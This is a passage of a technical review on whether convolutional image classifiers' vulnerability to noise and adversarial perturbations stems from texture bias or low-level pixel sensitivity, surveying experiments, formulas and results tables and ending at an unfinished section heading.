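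The best reply is that networks trained on photographs also have the mechanism behind the two-pixel result. They learn nearly even filters in many layers, and the more accurate ones are more sensitive to noise, as in the two-pixel task. If pooling already makes a network sensitive, proponents of texture bias need to show that relying on texture makes it more sensitive still. Networks trained on stylised images have lower error in noise, which may be evidence of this, but that training could also have changed how they pool.

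The reply also does not establish how much of the vulnerability comes from pooling. One way to find out would be to train two otherwise similar networks on photographs, one with ReLU and one with tanh. If the tanh network made just as many mistakes on noisy images, rectified noise could not be the main cause.

The two causes may also be hard to separate, because recognising a texture can involve pooling. Suppose one filter responds to fur, and a later layer averages its rectified responses over the whole image. Noise makes the filter respond weakly where there is no fur, and these false responses add up as they do in the two-pixel task. Reliance on texture would then cause sensitivity to noise through pooling, so both explanations would be partly right about the same network.

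### Random noise and deliberate attacks

G averages over random noise. Tomasini and colleagues write that they consider "typical perturbations instead of worst-case ones", so their results do not directly concern adversarial examples. Ford and colleagues' formula cannot be used to calculate the distance to the nearest error from G, because it requires an error rate in noise, which G does not provide.

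Singla and colleagues' two-dot experiment is more useful here because they ran a real attack on trained networks. The convolutional network was far easier to fool than the fully connected one, although neither had seen any texture. Vulnerability to attack therefore doesn't require reliance on texture either.

The same researchers' results on artificial signals are even harder to reconcile with texture bias as an explanation for this vulnerability. The waves are repeated patterns, so they are the closest thing to texture in these experiments. With 200 signals per class, the convolutional network was much more robust on the waves, where the average distance to an adversarial example was 0.326, than on the signals that pointed in random directions, where it was 0.024. However, these are clean one-dimensional signals, and a real texture such as fur is far less regular.

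### Strong responses without mistakes

In the two-pixel task, the networks with the highest G made the fewest mistakes on test images. This suggests that G may be a harmless side effect of good pooling. A network could respond strongly to noise and still give the right answer if the noise moves its response in a direction that does not affect the decision.

But the test images were clean, so the twelve-layer network's perfect accuracy isn't evidence of how it would do on noisy ones. Both explanations are meant to account for networks that classify clean images well and noisy images poorly.

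The two-dot example shows that this kind of sensitivity can cause mistakes in random noise. The best shift-invariant linear classifier adds up all d pixel values and answers "white dot" if the total is positive. Without noise, the total for a white dot is 1. White noise with a standard deviation of σ per pixel adds a random amount with a standard deviation of σ√d, so

error rate = Φ(−1 / (σ√d))

where Φ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below the given value. In a 224×224 image, √d is 224. Noise with σ = 0.0045, just over half of one brightness level out of 255, causes errors 16% of the time, and σ = 0.01 causes them 33% of the time. A classifier that looked only at the dot's own pixel would almost never err at either level.

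The calculation applies to the linear classifier and to the infinitely wide convolutional network, which Singla and colleagues proved has the same boundary. Trained networks of ordinary size may do better. For the distance task, we could find out by testing the existing networks on noisy images and counting their mistakes. Until then, the argument supports a conclusion about sensitivity to noise, and only indirectly one about failure in noise.

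### Two pixels and a photograph

A single lit pixel is the finest detail an image can contain, so if texture bias means a preference for fine local detail, the networks in this task may be texture-biased after all.

However, these images lack the repeating patterns of a texture. When the set distance is 14 pixels, a pair of lit pixels 13 apart is close and a pair 15 apart is distant. A patch nine pixels wide contains at most one pixel of either pair, so the network has to combine information from places more than nine pixels apart. It relies on the arrangement of parts, which is closer to shape than to texture, and it was still sensitive to noise.

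Convolutional networks exploit fine detail that is not texture. In *Adding biological constraints to CNNs makes image classification more human-like and robust*, Malhotra, Evans and Bowers (2019) report that standard networks tend to learn low-level, high-frequency features when these predict the class. Broadening the term "texture bias" to include all such features would make it hard to distinguish from low-level sensitivity as an explanation.

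The empty background is a more serious problem. Averaging over 100 pixels raises G in the two-pixel task because it weakens an isolated lit pixel much more than rectified noise. If the image instead contained a bright object many times wider than the averaging window, averaging would hardly change the object's brightness but would cut the squared rectified noise to about a third. G would then fall by about two thirds or more, instead of rising 32-fold as in the earlier example. The predicted growth in sensitivity therefore depends on the signal being confined to a few small points.

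Two lit pixels may still be a good model of the inner layers of a network, even if they do not resemble a photograph. A filter that detects beaks responds strongly at a single place in the image and not at all over most of it, so its output looks much like a lit pixel on an empty background. If many filters behave this way, noise should build up in networks trained on photographs too. The two-pixel task is a poor model for filters that respond over large areas.

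### Finding faint patterns in noise

Varying the pattern a network has to find is one way to get past the limits of two pixels. Reith and Wandell (2020), in *A Convolutional Neural Network Reaches Optimal Sensitivity*, trained networks to decide whether a faint pattern was present on an even grey background. They simulated a camera in which each pixel captures about 300 photons on average. Photons arrive at random, so the count at each pixel varies with a standard deviation of about 17.

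They compared the networks with an ideal observer, a calculation that uses the exact pattern and the statistics of the noise to choose the more likely answer. No detector can do better on average. Their measure of performance was

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

where z is the inverse of the function Φ above. A detector that reports the pattern in 77% of images that contain it and in 23% of those that don't has a d′ of about 1.5. Contrast sensitivity is 1 divided by the contrast needed to reach that level. High sensitivity is good here, because it means that the network responds to the pattern despite the noise, whereas a high G means that it responds to the noise.

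For a faint pattern that changes the average photon count at pixel i by sᵢ, the ideal observer's performance is approximately

d′ = √(Σsᵢ² / 300)

For a grating that goes from dark to light and back once across the simulated sensor, which is 238 pixels wide, this gives a d′ of 1.5 at a contrast of about 0.05%. At that contrast, each pixel's average photon count varies by about 0.15 in either direction, less than a hundredth of the noise. The ideal observer can detect the grating because it combines evidence from more than 56,000 pixels.

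For each pattern and contrast, the researchers trained a new ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on 300,000 noisy samples. They also trained a linear support vector machine, which separates the two classes with a flat boundary as far from the training images as possible. The table shows how far each model's sensitivity fell below the ideal observer's.

| Pattern | ResNet-18 | Linear classifier |
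|---|---|---|
| Striped gratings | 3% | 63% |
| Faces | 6% | about two thirds |
| Regular textures | 18% | 64% |
| Irregular textures | 60–67% | about the same |
| Grating with scrambled pixels | 70% | about 62% |

The textures came from cellular automata, simple rules that fill a grid one row at a time. Some rules eventually produce a repeating pattern, while others keep producing irregular ones.

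ResNet-18 uses ReLUs and shares its filters across positions, yet it came close to the theoretical limit for gratings, faces and disks of every size tested. Reith and Wandell also hid a small striped patch in one of 16 places. The network was about half as sensitive as when the patch was always in one known place, but so was the ideal observer. ReLUs and shared filters therefore probably don't always make a network bad at coping with noise. Training probably matters more, because these networks learned from noisy images, while those in the two-pixel task learned from clean ones. However, the experiment covered only one kind of noise, and each network had to detect just one pattern.

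The results for textures partly support the texture-bias explanation. Scrambling the pixels of a grating doesn't affect the ideal observer, because its formula ignores where each pixel is. The linear classifier learned the new arrangement just as easily, but ResNet-18 lost 70% of its sensitivity relative to the ideal, although the noise destroyed no more information than before. A network that relied on irregular texture might therefore fail at noise levels that still leave enough information for the task.

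Fine detail alone did not cause the problem. The network performed close to the ideal observer even on the finest stripes the sensor could record, and it did fairly well on repeating textures. Reith and Wandell suggest that the network has too few weights for irregular patterns. The first layer of ResNet-18 has 64 filters of 7×7 pixels, or 3,136 weights, about 2% of the number the ideal observer needs. The later layers have millions more weights, so this can be only part of the explanation.

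It is also unclear how far the result applies to natural textures. The irregular pattern was identical in every image that contained it, so the task was to find a fixed arrangement of pixels. No two patches of fur match pixel for pixel, so a network that recognises fur has to use properties that the patches share. The results also varied with architecture. VGG-16 and AlexNet were about half as sensitive to faces as the ideal observer and did badly even on the regular textures, but the researchers tuned the training of these two networks less.

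### The same images, two tasks

Researchers can also keep the images the same and change the task. Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021) did this in *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*, using images that were each the average of a handwritten digit from MNIST and a photograph from CIFAR-10. Some networks learned to name the digit and others to name the object in the photograph.

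The researchers attacked the networks with the fast gradient sign method, using nine values of ε from 0 to 0.3. If f(ε) is the accuracy under an attack of strength ε, their measure is

robustness = [ (1 / 0.3) · ∫ f(ε) dε ] / f(0)

with the integral running from 0 to 0.3. This is the average accuracy over the whole range divided by the accuracy on clean images. If accuracy starts at 80%, falls in a straight line to zero at ε = 0.15 and stays there, the average is 20% and the robustness is 0.25. Dividing by f(0) lets the researchers compare networks that start from different accuracies, provided that random guessing would be equally successful in each case.

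They trained 20 copies of each network from different random starting weights, without any defence against attacks. The table gives the average robustness after training.

| Images and task | ResNet-50 | Fully connected |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, name the digit | 0.572 | 0.313 |
| CIFAR-10, name the object | 0.139 | 0.034 |
| Blended, name the digit | 0.296 | 0.150 |
| Blended, name the object | 0.084 | 0.023 |

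The results for LeNet were similar. On the same blended images, networks that classified the digit were much more robust than networks that classified the object. Kunhardt and colleagues conclude that the task itself affects robustness. They suggest that MNIST networks are harder to fool partly because recognizing digits depends so much on shape, which fits the texture-bias explanation.

Contrast could also explain the difference. Digits are white strokes on black, while objects in photographs often stand out much less from their surroundings. A perturbation of a given size is therefore smaller relative to the digit's contrast than to the object's, so low-level sensitivity alone would make the digit task more robust. The experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

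Contrast also affects the comparison between plain and blended images. Averaging a digit with a photograph halves the digit's contrast, while the attack stays the same size. If halving the contrast also halves the perturbation needed, the robustness score should fall by about half. It fell from 0.572 to 0.296 in ResNet-50 and from 0.313 to 0.150 in the fully connected network. The photograph's content, including its texture, may therefore have lowered robustness little by itself, although Kunhardt and colleagues attribute the drop to the greater complexity of the blended images.

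The low scores for objects also need careful interpretation. A network that began at 80% accuracy and guessed at random under any attack would score 0.125, so most of these scores are close to or below chance. The range of ε is also very wide. An ε of 0.3 is about 76 brightness levels, far more than the four common in ImageNet tests, so the score depends mostly on perturbations that people can easily see.

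In every row, the fully connected network was less robust than ResNet-50. Singla and colleagues, however, found fully connected networks more robust than convolutional ones. They used a stronger attack, with ten steps instead of one. The architectures also differed, so neither result necessarily holds for all convolutional networks.

Kunhardt and colleagues then tested whether robustness carries over from one task to another. LeNet trained on MNIST and then on CIFAR-10 scored 0.109, compared with 0.097 for LeNet trained on CIFAR-10 alone. The same sequence slightly lowered the fully connected network's score and made no significant difference in ResNet-50 for most of training, though it lowered the final score. Learning a task that depends on shape did not give these networks robustness that lasted after training on photographs.

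### The missing experiment

To separate the two explanations, researchers could train networks on a spatial task, add texture in controlled amounts and then attack the networks. Parts of this experiment have been done. Singla and colleagues attacked networks trained on images without texture, but did not add texture. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) varies the strength and noisiness of shape, texture and colour in synthetic images, which offers a way to control the amount of texture. It examines which cue networks prefer, not how easily an attack can fool them.

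The distance task would be a good starting point because it has a known limit on robustness. Suppose lit pixels have a brightness of 1 and the set distance is 14. Pixels at positions 5 and 18 are then a close pair, and pixels at 5 and 20 are a distant one. Changing one image into the other switches one pixel off and another on, which has an L2 norm of √2. Any classifier that labels both images correctly must change its answer somewhere between them, so at least one of them can be misclassified after a change of at most √2/2, or about 0.71. If an attack typically succeeds at 0.05, the network is far more fragile than the task requires. An ideal observer could set a similar limit for random noise.

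Researchers could then replace each lit pixel with a small textured patch. In one version of the task, the texture would be unrelated to the answer. In others, it would match the correct answer in 75% or 100% of the training images, giving networks increasing reason to rely on it. The patches would need the same contrast in every version to avoid the problem with the blended digits. Test images in which texture and distance pointed to different answers would show how much each network relied on texture. The researchers would also measure accuracy in white noise and use a many-step attack to find the smallest perturbation that caused an error.

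If texture bias causes the vulnerability, networks should be close to the limit when texture is uninformative and become more fragile as they rely on it more. If low-level sensitivity causes it, they should be fragile in every version of the task, and changing their pooling or activation function should matter more than changing the texture. Both causes could also contribute, with networks fragile even without texture and more so once they learn to use it. The experiment would then show how much each cause contributes.

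## Whether convolutional networks prefer texture at all

The texture-bias explanation assumes that convolutional networks rely on texture, but "rely" can mean several things. A network can use shape if training can teach it to classify by shape. It prefers texture if it classifies by texture when texture and shape indicate different classes. It depends on texture if removing texture from ordinary photographs greatly reduces its accuracy on them.

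A network can prefer texture without depending on it. For example, a network might recognise a cat equally well by its coat or its outline, but go by the coat when the two disagree. It would still recognise a cat with a blurred coat.

The texture-bias explanation of vulnerability to random noise requires networks to depend on texture, but not to prefer it over shape. White noise hides a cat's coat without replacing it with elephant skin, so the network doesn't have to choose between conflicting cues. Its accuracy depends on how well it copes with the cues that remain. Preference matters more for adversarial perturbations if they add traces of another class's texture, as the texture-bias explanation requires. But those traces are faint, whereas the cue-conflict test uses textures at full strength.

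### What networks can learn about shape

Hermann and colleagues found that convolutional networks learn shape easily when trained to, so any dependence on texture is not due to an inability to learn shape. Their fairest comparison of the two used Navon figures, which are large letters built from small copies of another letter, such as an H made of many small S's. The large letter counts as the shape and the small ones as the texture, and a perfect observer could name either equally well. AlexNet and ResNet-50 both learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet needed less data and training time to learn the large letter than the small ones.

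Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2022), in *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks*, examined whether networks learn how an object's parts are arranged. They trained a base network whose final units each saw only a small window of the image, 11 pixels wide in the narrowest version. They then froze it and trained a second network on its outputs from the whole image, so the second network could learn, for instance, that a wheel sits below a door. For comparison, they trained another copy of the second network after shuffling the positions of the base network's outputs. Shuffling the outputs destroys the arrangement but leaves each part intact, and it avoids the false edges created by cutting up the image itself.

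On hand-drawn sketches, which have no surface texture, the second network raised accuracy considerably when the windows were small, and shuffling reduced the gain. On animal photographs and ImageNet, the gain was smaller and disappeared with shuffling. When the second network could not combine different positions, it helped only slightly, so the extra layers alone do not explain the gains.

When the researchers shuffled the outputs only at test time, using 11-pixel windows, some ImageNet classes kept 91% of their score and others only 5%. Zebra, brain coral and rapeseed were among the least affected classes, and water tower, electric locomotive and horse cart were among the most affected. A single figure for a network's use of texture therefore averages over very different cases.

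Even on sketches, widening the base network's windows beyond 47 pixels helped little. A 47-pixel window covers about 4% of the image. Farahat and colleagues conclude that networks learn how nearby parts fit together, but found no evidence that they capture an object's global shape. Alvarez and colleagues (2024) reached a similar result with an index that measures, separately from texture, how well a network represents the overall arrangement of parts. Across 92 models, including transformers, sensitivity to this arrangement was low to modest.

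### What decides the preferred cue

In the original cue-conflict test, ResNet-50 chose shape over texture 22% of the time. Wolff and Wolff, in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, suspected that the test images favoured texture, because style transfer spreads the texture over the whole picture, including the background, while the shape occupies only part of it. They kept an ordinary ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 and changed only the test images. The last column of the table gives the share of images that the network classified by either cue.

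| Test images | Shape share | Either cue |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.4% | 65.8% |
| White background | 66.3% | 66.3% |
| White background, complete shapes only | 72.8% | 66.5% |
| White background, object at half size | 87.7% | 57.1% |
| White background, object at quarter size | 89.1% | 42.7% |

Whitening the background turned a clear preference for texture into a clear preference for shape. It also made the outline stand out more, but that cannot fully explain the change, because the shape share was still 55.2% when the researchers placed the objects on a landscape.

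The effect of size follows from geometry. A square object 100 pixels wide has 10,000 pixels of surface but only about 400 of outline. Halving its width cuts the surface to a quarter but the outline only to half. The results for small objects should be read with some caution, though, because the network recognised neither cue in many more of those images.

In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) filled the silhouettes of objects with the texture of other objects. These images also had no background texture, but the networks still preferred texture to shape. Wolff and Wolff point out that a silhouette lacks the contours inside an object, such as those of a cat's eyes and legs, which style transfer preserves. If they are right, the networks' preference for shape in the masked images depends largely on these inner contours.

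Wolff and Wolff also trained networks on simple images that each contained two of ten features: three shapes, three textures and four colours. They then combined features from different classes and recorded which one decided the network's answer. Networks preferred features that covered more pixels. When the researchers made the large features small and the small ones large, the order of preference reversed, and no type of feature had a consistent advantage. Networks also preferred a feature less when it varied more within its class, more closely resembled a feature of another class, or was missing from some of its class's images. Wolff and Wolff call these three factors noise, but they are properties of the training data, not random changes to pixels.

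How the original test is scored also affects the result. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim and colleagues averaged results over many ImageNet-trained convolutional networks. When the networks could choose any class, they named the shape in 4% of the cue-conflict images and the texture in 21%. When the researchers considered only preselected classes, the figures were 20% and 30%. The networks named texture more often under both rules, but shape's share of the shape and texture answers, calculated from these averages, was 16% under the first rule and 40% under the second.

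Kim and colleagues also asked 88 people to identify the shapes and textures. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.73 for the shapes but 0.29 for the textures. People's strong preference for shape in the original test may therefore come partly from images whose textures they could not recognise.

### Training data or architecture

Training has a large effect on the preference for texture, even when the test stays the same. Hermann and colleagues trained versions of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, each with more changes to the training photographs than the last, and tested each version on the original cue-conflict images. Each row in the table keeps the changes from the rows above.

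| Training | Shape share | Shape answers | Texture answers | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% |
| + colour distortion | 25.8% | 15.3% | 44.2% | 76.9% |
| + blur | 30.7% | 17.2% | 38.8% | 76.8% |
| + Gaussian noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% |
| + larger crops | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% |
| + changes applied more often | 55.2% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 72.0% |
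| + longer training | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% |

A network's shape share can rise merely because the network gets worse at recognising texture. Here, though, the number of shape answers more than tripled, so the network did come to use shape more. It also lost 5.5 points of accuracy on ordinary photographs. ImageNet contains many dog breeds with similar outlines, and coat texture helps tell them apart.

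Architecture mattered less. With standard cropping, the four convolutional networks in one comparison ranged from 11.2% shape decisions for VGG-16 to 28.2% for AlexNet, a spread of 17 points, compared with 43 points between the first and last rows of the table. Networks that used self-attention instead of convolution differed little from convolutional ones. Changing the training objective also had small effects, and the networks favoured texture with every objective. Hermann and colleagues could extract more shape information from a network's later layers than its decisions used, so some of the preference arises because the network gives little weight to information it already has.

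These results suggest that the preference comes mostly from the training photographs. Convolution may still contribute, because its small filters make fine detail easier to detect.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, tested which cues networks depend on rather than which they prefer. They weakened one cue at a time in ordinary photographs and measured how much accuracy remained.

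The researchers used 800 ImageNet photographs, 50 for each of 16 everyday categories. They weakened shape by cutting each photograph into a grid of squares and shuffling the squares. A 3×3 grid mainly disrupts global shape, while a 6×6 grid also breaks up local shape, such as the contour of a head. They weakened texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but largely preserves strong edges. They removed colour by converting the photographs to greyscale.

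Twenty people saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise mask, and chose from a list of category names. Geirhos and colleagues had used category icons instead, which Burgert and colleagues suspect made people more likely to choose by shape. Eight convolutional networks and four transformers classified the same pictures. The table shows each observer's accuracy as a percentage of its accuracy on the unaltered photographs.

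| Observer | Global shape weakened | Local shape weakened | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| MobileNetV3 | 79.5% | 21.7% | 76.1% | 85.9% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
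| ViT (transformer) | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP (transformer trained with captions) | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Every network lost the most accuracy when Burgert and colleagues broke up local shape. The standard ResNet-50 kept about 80% of its accuracy with weakened texture but only 28% with weakened local shape. The researchers conclude that convolutional networks have no inherent texture bias and rely mainly on local shape. They don't regard this reliance as a fixed property of the architecture either, because better training more than doubled ResNet-50's accuracy on the finely shuffled images.

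The pattern held across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, 88% of which depended more on local shape than on texture. The exceptions included corn, zebra and stone wall. But texture mattered more than it did with 16 broad categories, and accuracy after filtering averaged 62% of its original value across the classes. The need to distinguish between similar objects probably explains part of the difference. Networks trained on satellite images depended even more on texture, which is unsurprising for classes such as farmland.

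The comparison with people gives the paper's title less support. When texture was weakened, the standard ResNet-50 lost 20.5% of its accuracy and people lost 2.1%, a roughly tenfold difference. When local shape was weakened, the network lost about three times as much as people did. The texture-bias explanation is meant to explain why networks handle noise worse than people, so the network's greater dependence on texture than people's matters even if the network depends more on local shape.

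The term "local shape" is also too narrow for what the shuffling destroys. The squares of a 6×6 grid are about 37 pixels wide. A 33-pixel window, like those of the largest BagNet, fits inside a square in only 25 of roughly 1,400 positions, so the cuts run through nearly all windows. Even a network that ignored the arrangement of parts entirely would therefore lose much of its accuracy. The result shows that networks need intact features some tens of pixels wide, which could be a beak, a contour or one of the larger patches on a giraffe.

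Shuffling also adds straight edges where the squares meet. As a control, the researchers drew the edges from shuffled pictures onto unshuffled ones. With an 8×8 grid, these edges alone reduced the standard ResNet-50's score to 54%, and shuffling reduced it to 7%. False edges could account for up to about half of the loss in that network, although they also interrupt real contours. ConvNeXtV2 scored 91% with the added edges and 35% with shuffling, so for that network the disrupted content mattered much more than the false edges.

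### Leaking cues, squares and circles

Kayyam (2026) disputes the conclusion of Burgert and colleagues in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, the slides for a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. Kayyam objects that suppression never removes a cue completely and that what remains affects the result. Burgert and colleagues concede that their filters only reduce each cue. In their own measurements, with nearly the same filter settings as in the main experiment, the smoothed images kept about half of their texture, while the finely shuffled ones kept less than a fifth of their shape. This imbalance makes the networks look less dependent on texture than they would if both cues were equally weak.

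Kayyam's own experiment used much simpler images of 28×28 pixels. In all 5,000 training images, squares contained a grating and circles contained dots, so either shape or texture was enough to classify them. The size and position of the objects varied at random, so neither indicated the class. Kayyam trained small networks from scratch for ten passes over the data, without altering the images, and repeated each condition ten times. The 2,000 test images were balanced between the two classes.

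The networks classified images almost perfectly when shape and texture agreed. When Kayyam swapped the textures, putting dots in squares and gratings in circles, the networks classified the images by texture, and accuracy by shape collapsed. They also did better on images that contained only texture than on images that contained only shape. Kayyam argues that the two kinds of test agree, and that local filters and pooling build texture bias into convolutional networks.

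The experiment is good evidence that a network can ignore a shape that predicts the class perfectly, but weaker evidence about the cause. Kayyam also tested a fully connected network and a transformer, and both did better with texture alone than with shape alone. A fully connected network has no local filters or pooling, so the preference for texture may come from the images. A convolutional network with sparse activations, in which fewer units respond at once, relied more on shape, but this advantage did not carry over to textured versions of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

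In images this small, the shapes differ much less than the textures. A square 12 pixels wide covers 144 pixels and a circle of the same width covers about 113, so the outlines differ by only about 31 pixels at the corners, while the textures differ across the whole object. According to Wolff and Wolff's results, any network should prefer texture in such images, whatever its architecture. The texture-only images also contain more texture than the training images, because Kayyam filled the entire picture to avoid revealing a shape. With only two shapes and two textures, the experiment cannot show whether the preference would hold for larger objects or more distinctive outlines.

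Kayyam and Burgert disagree less about the facts than their papers' titles suggest. In the abstract of *Position: Evidence and Implications of Texture Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, Kayyam attributes most evidence of shape bias to reliance on local fragments rather than on an object's global structure. Burgert and colleagues also found that networks rely on local shape, but they count it as shape, whereas Kayyam does not accept it as an understanding of shape. Kayyam also acknowledges that whether networks have an inherent bias is a separate question from which cue is more informative in natural images.

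### Equal damage to shape and texture

A fair test of dependence would damage shape and texture equally. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to do this with a common scale. They described each image by simple measurements of its fine and coarse detail in different regions, then found the combinations of measurements that best separated the 16 categories in clean images. Their measure of separation and their damage index are

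J = spread between categories / spread within categories

damage = 1 − J(altered images) / J(clean images)

If blurring halves J, the damage is 0.5. A distortion of shape that also halves J counts as equally strong.

Jiang and colleagues blurred photographs to weaken texture and warped them over a grid to weaken shape. At similar levels of damage, all five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy under blur than under warping. This reverses the ranking Burgert and colleagues found and suggests that the networks depend more on texture than on shape.

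The reversal may not come from the matching alone, because Jiang and colleagues also changed how they weakened the cues. Ordinary blur softens contours as well as surfaces. In a check of one typical setting, it reduced two measures of edge structure to 79% and 57% of their original values. Warping bends an object without cutting it up. Tomasini and colleagues and Petrini and colleagues found that convolutional networks learn to ignore small, smooth deformations, so the networks may tolerate warping even if they depend heavily on shape. The damage index also depends on which measurements were chosen, and these may not capture what a trained network uses.

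Researchers therefore have not settled whether texture or shape matters more in photographs, and the answer may always depend on how they weaken each cue. But the texture-bias explanation can be right even if texture matters no more than shape, as long as losing texture lowers accuracy enough to account for the errors in noise.

Neither suppression study tested this, because smoothing removes fine detail, whereas noise covers it with false detail. Researchers could compare the two on the same photographs. If noise harms a network only by hiding texture, it should reduce accuracy no more than removing all texture while keeping the contours. Any further loss would have to come from damage to the contours or from the network's response to the noise itself.

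## Whether robustness follows shape preference or low-level sensitivity

If convolutional networks are vulnerable to noise because they rely on texture, training them to rely on shape should make them more robust. If the cause is low-level sensitivity, they should become more robust only when small pixel changes affect their responses less, whether or not their preference for texture changes.

The texture-bias explanation predicts that any training that moves a network from texture towards shape will reduce errors on random noise and on corruptions that damage surfaces more than outlines, such as rain and snow. Only the extended version of the explanation covers adversarial perturbations. The low-level explanation predicts that robustness to both random noise and adversarial perturbations will improve as a network's responses to small changes shrink. It predicts little about fog or low contrast,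 which change an image smoothly and by large amounts.

Few experiments change either shape preference or low-level sensitivity without also changing the other. Most training that makes networks favour shape also changes how they respond to fine detail.

### Attacks on a network trained without useful texture

Geirhos and colleagues trained a network on Stylized-ImageNet, where texture no longer predicts the class. The network based 81% of its cue-conflict decisions on shape and made fewer errors in random noise. But in The Register's *Object-recognition AI*, Geirhos said that it was still susceptible to adversarial examples, and that a shape bias was therefore "not a solution" to them.

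He gave no accuracy figures, so the network may have improved a little, but a large improvement is unlikely. Gavrikov compared 48 ImageNet models, including networks trained on stylised images, and found that the models most robust to attack had all undergone adversarial training.

This is strong evidence against extending the texture-bias explanation to adversarial perturbations. Training on stylised images had closed about four fifths of the gap in shape share between the standard network and humans. If texture preference were the main cause of vulnerability to attack, that shift should have removed much of the vulnerability.

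Gavrikov removed fine detail from test images at four cutoffs and divided each model's average accuracy by its accuracy on clean images. The ratio was 0.63 for the standard ResNet-50 and 0.56 for the network trained on stylised images, so the shape-trained network depended slightly more on fine detail. This fits Geirhos and colleagues' suggestion that it had come to rely on sharp edges, which may explain why a shape-trained network can still overreact to small pixel changes.

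### Training on blurred photographs

Blurring the training images also makes networks favour shape, but it does so by removing fine detail. Jang and Tong (2024), in *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, trained eight convolutional networks on greyscale ImageNet photographs in three ways. Standard training used only clear images. Weak-blur training used 69.4% clear images, and most of the rest were only slightly blurred. Strong-blur training used Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 pixels, each equally often.

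The strong-blur networks chose shape over texture more than 60% of the time, while weak blur raised that rate only slightly. Strong blur also changed the networks' low-level responses. Units in the standard networks responded most to gratings with fine stripes, while units in the strong-blur networks responded most to gratings with much coarser stripes.

Jang and Tong then tested the networks on 19 kinds of corruption from ImageNet-C. Blur training significantly improved accuracy on 14 of them. The strong-blur networks did much better on all four kinds of pixel noise (Gaussian, shot, impulse and speckle) and on every kind of blur. They also did better on JPEG compression, pixelation and elastic distortion. Strong-blur training did not help with snow, frost, fog, brightness, spatter, saturation or reduced contrast.

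The gains in pixel noise are what the texture-bias explanation predicts, but a lower sensitivity to fine detail could produce them without any change in preference. Blurring an image with a standard deviation of σ pixels leaves a share of

remaining noise energy = 1 / (4πσ²)

of the white noise in it. For σ = 2 this is about 2%. A network that responds as if it had blurred its input by two pixels therefore escapes nearly all of the noise, while an object that fills much of the picture remains recognisable.

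Among the other corruptions, training on stylised images reduced errors under snow and low contrast but increased them under defocus blur. Blur training helped with defocus blur but not with snow or low contrast. Both kinds of training made networks favour shape, so if that preference produced the robustness, both should have helped with much the same corruptions. The difference is easier to explain by what each network saw in training. However, the two studies also trained their networks differently in other respects, and the network trained on stylised images was less accurate on clean photographs, which also affects the comparison.

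Blur training helped a little against adversarial attacks. With an L∞ budget of 0.001, accuracy rose from 13.61% for the standard networks to 19.63% for the strong-blur ones. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that budget is about a quarter of one brightness level, which is less than an ordinary digital image can record. The strong-blur networks still misclassified about four in five images under this attack, even though they chose shape most of the time. With an L2 budget of 1, accuracy was 4.47% for the standard networks, 7.14% after weak blur and 12.04% after strong blur.

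Three transformers that Jang and Tong trained on blurred images also tended to have a stronger shape preference and to be more robust to corruptions, so the effect of blur does not depend on convolution.

### Fixed filters at the input

A more direct way to alter a network's low-level responses is to choose its first filters by hand. In *Biological convolutions improve DNN robustness to noise and generalisation*, Evans, Malhotra and Bowers (2021) gave networks fixed filters modelled on biological vision, mainly Gabor filters. These have the same striped form as the patches in Gabor noise and resemble the patterns that cells in the primary visual cortex respond to. Networks with the fixed filters tolerated noise better than networks that learned every filter, and were around 20–30% more accurate on new kinds of test images.

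The improvement on noisy images supports the low-level explanation, because the researchers changed how the network first responds to pixels but not its training images. However, Evans and colleagues describe the problem as shortcut learning, such as using texture instead of shape, and credit the fixed filters with discouraging it. Better accuracy on new kinds of images could mean that the networks relied less on texture. *Making neural networks more neural* (Freeman, 2026), a commentary on work by Kang and colleagues, describes a similar result. Their network had hard-wired first-layer filters and was trained on photographs, but it performed well on sketches, unlike conventional networks.

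Fixed filters may also protect a network against one kind of noise while making it more sensitive to another. Co and colleagues found that Gabor noise, which has a striped pattern, already disrupts ordinary networks more than random noise does. A network made of Gabor filters might resist white noise but be even more sensitive to stripes.

It is doubtful that such filters protect against attack. The best-known design is the VOneBlock, a front end that imitates the primary visual cortex. Its designers, Dapello and colleagues, reported in 2020 that it made ResNets more robust to corruptions and to attack without reducing accuracy on clean photographs. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, had to leave seven VOne models out of their tests because AutoAttack, a standard set of four strong attacks, did not run on them. They attribute this to altered or masked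 gradients. Most attacks use the gradient to find small pixel changes that raise the network's loss. If a front end distorts the gradient, an attack can fail even though harmful perturbations exist. Hoak and colleagues suspect that this led earlier studies to overestimate the robustness of VOne models.

Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2025) combine the VOneBlock front end with another component to form what they call Early Vision Networks. They describe the VOneBlock as improving robustness overall.

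### Adversarial training and shape preference

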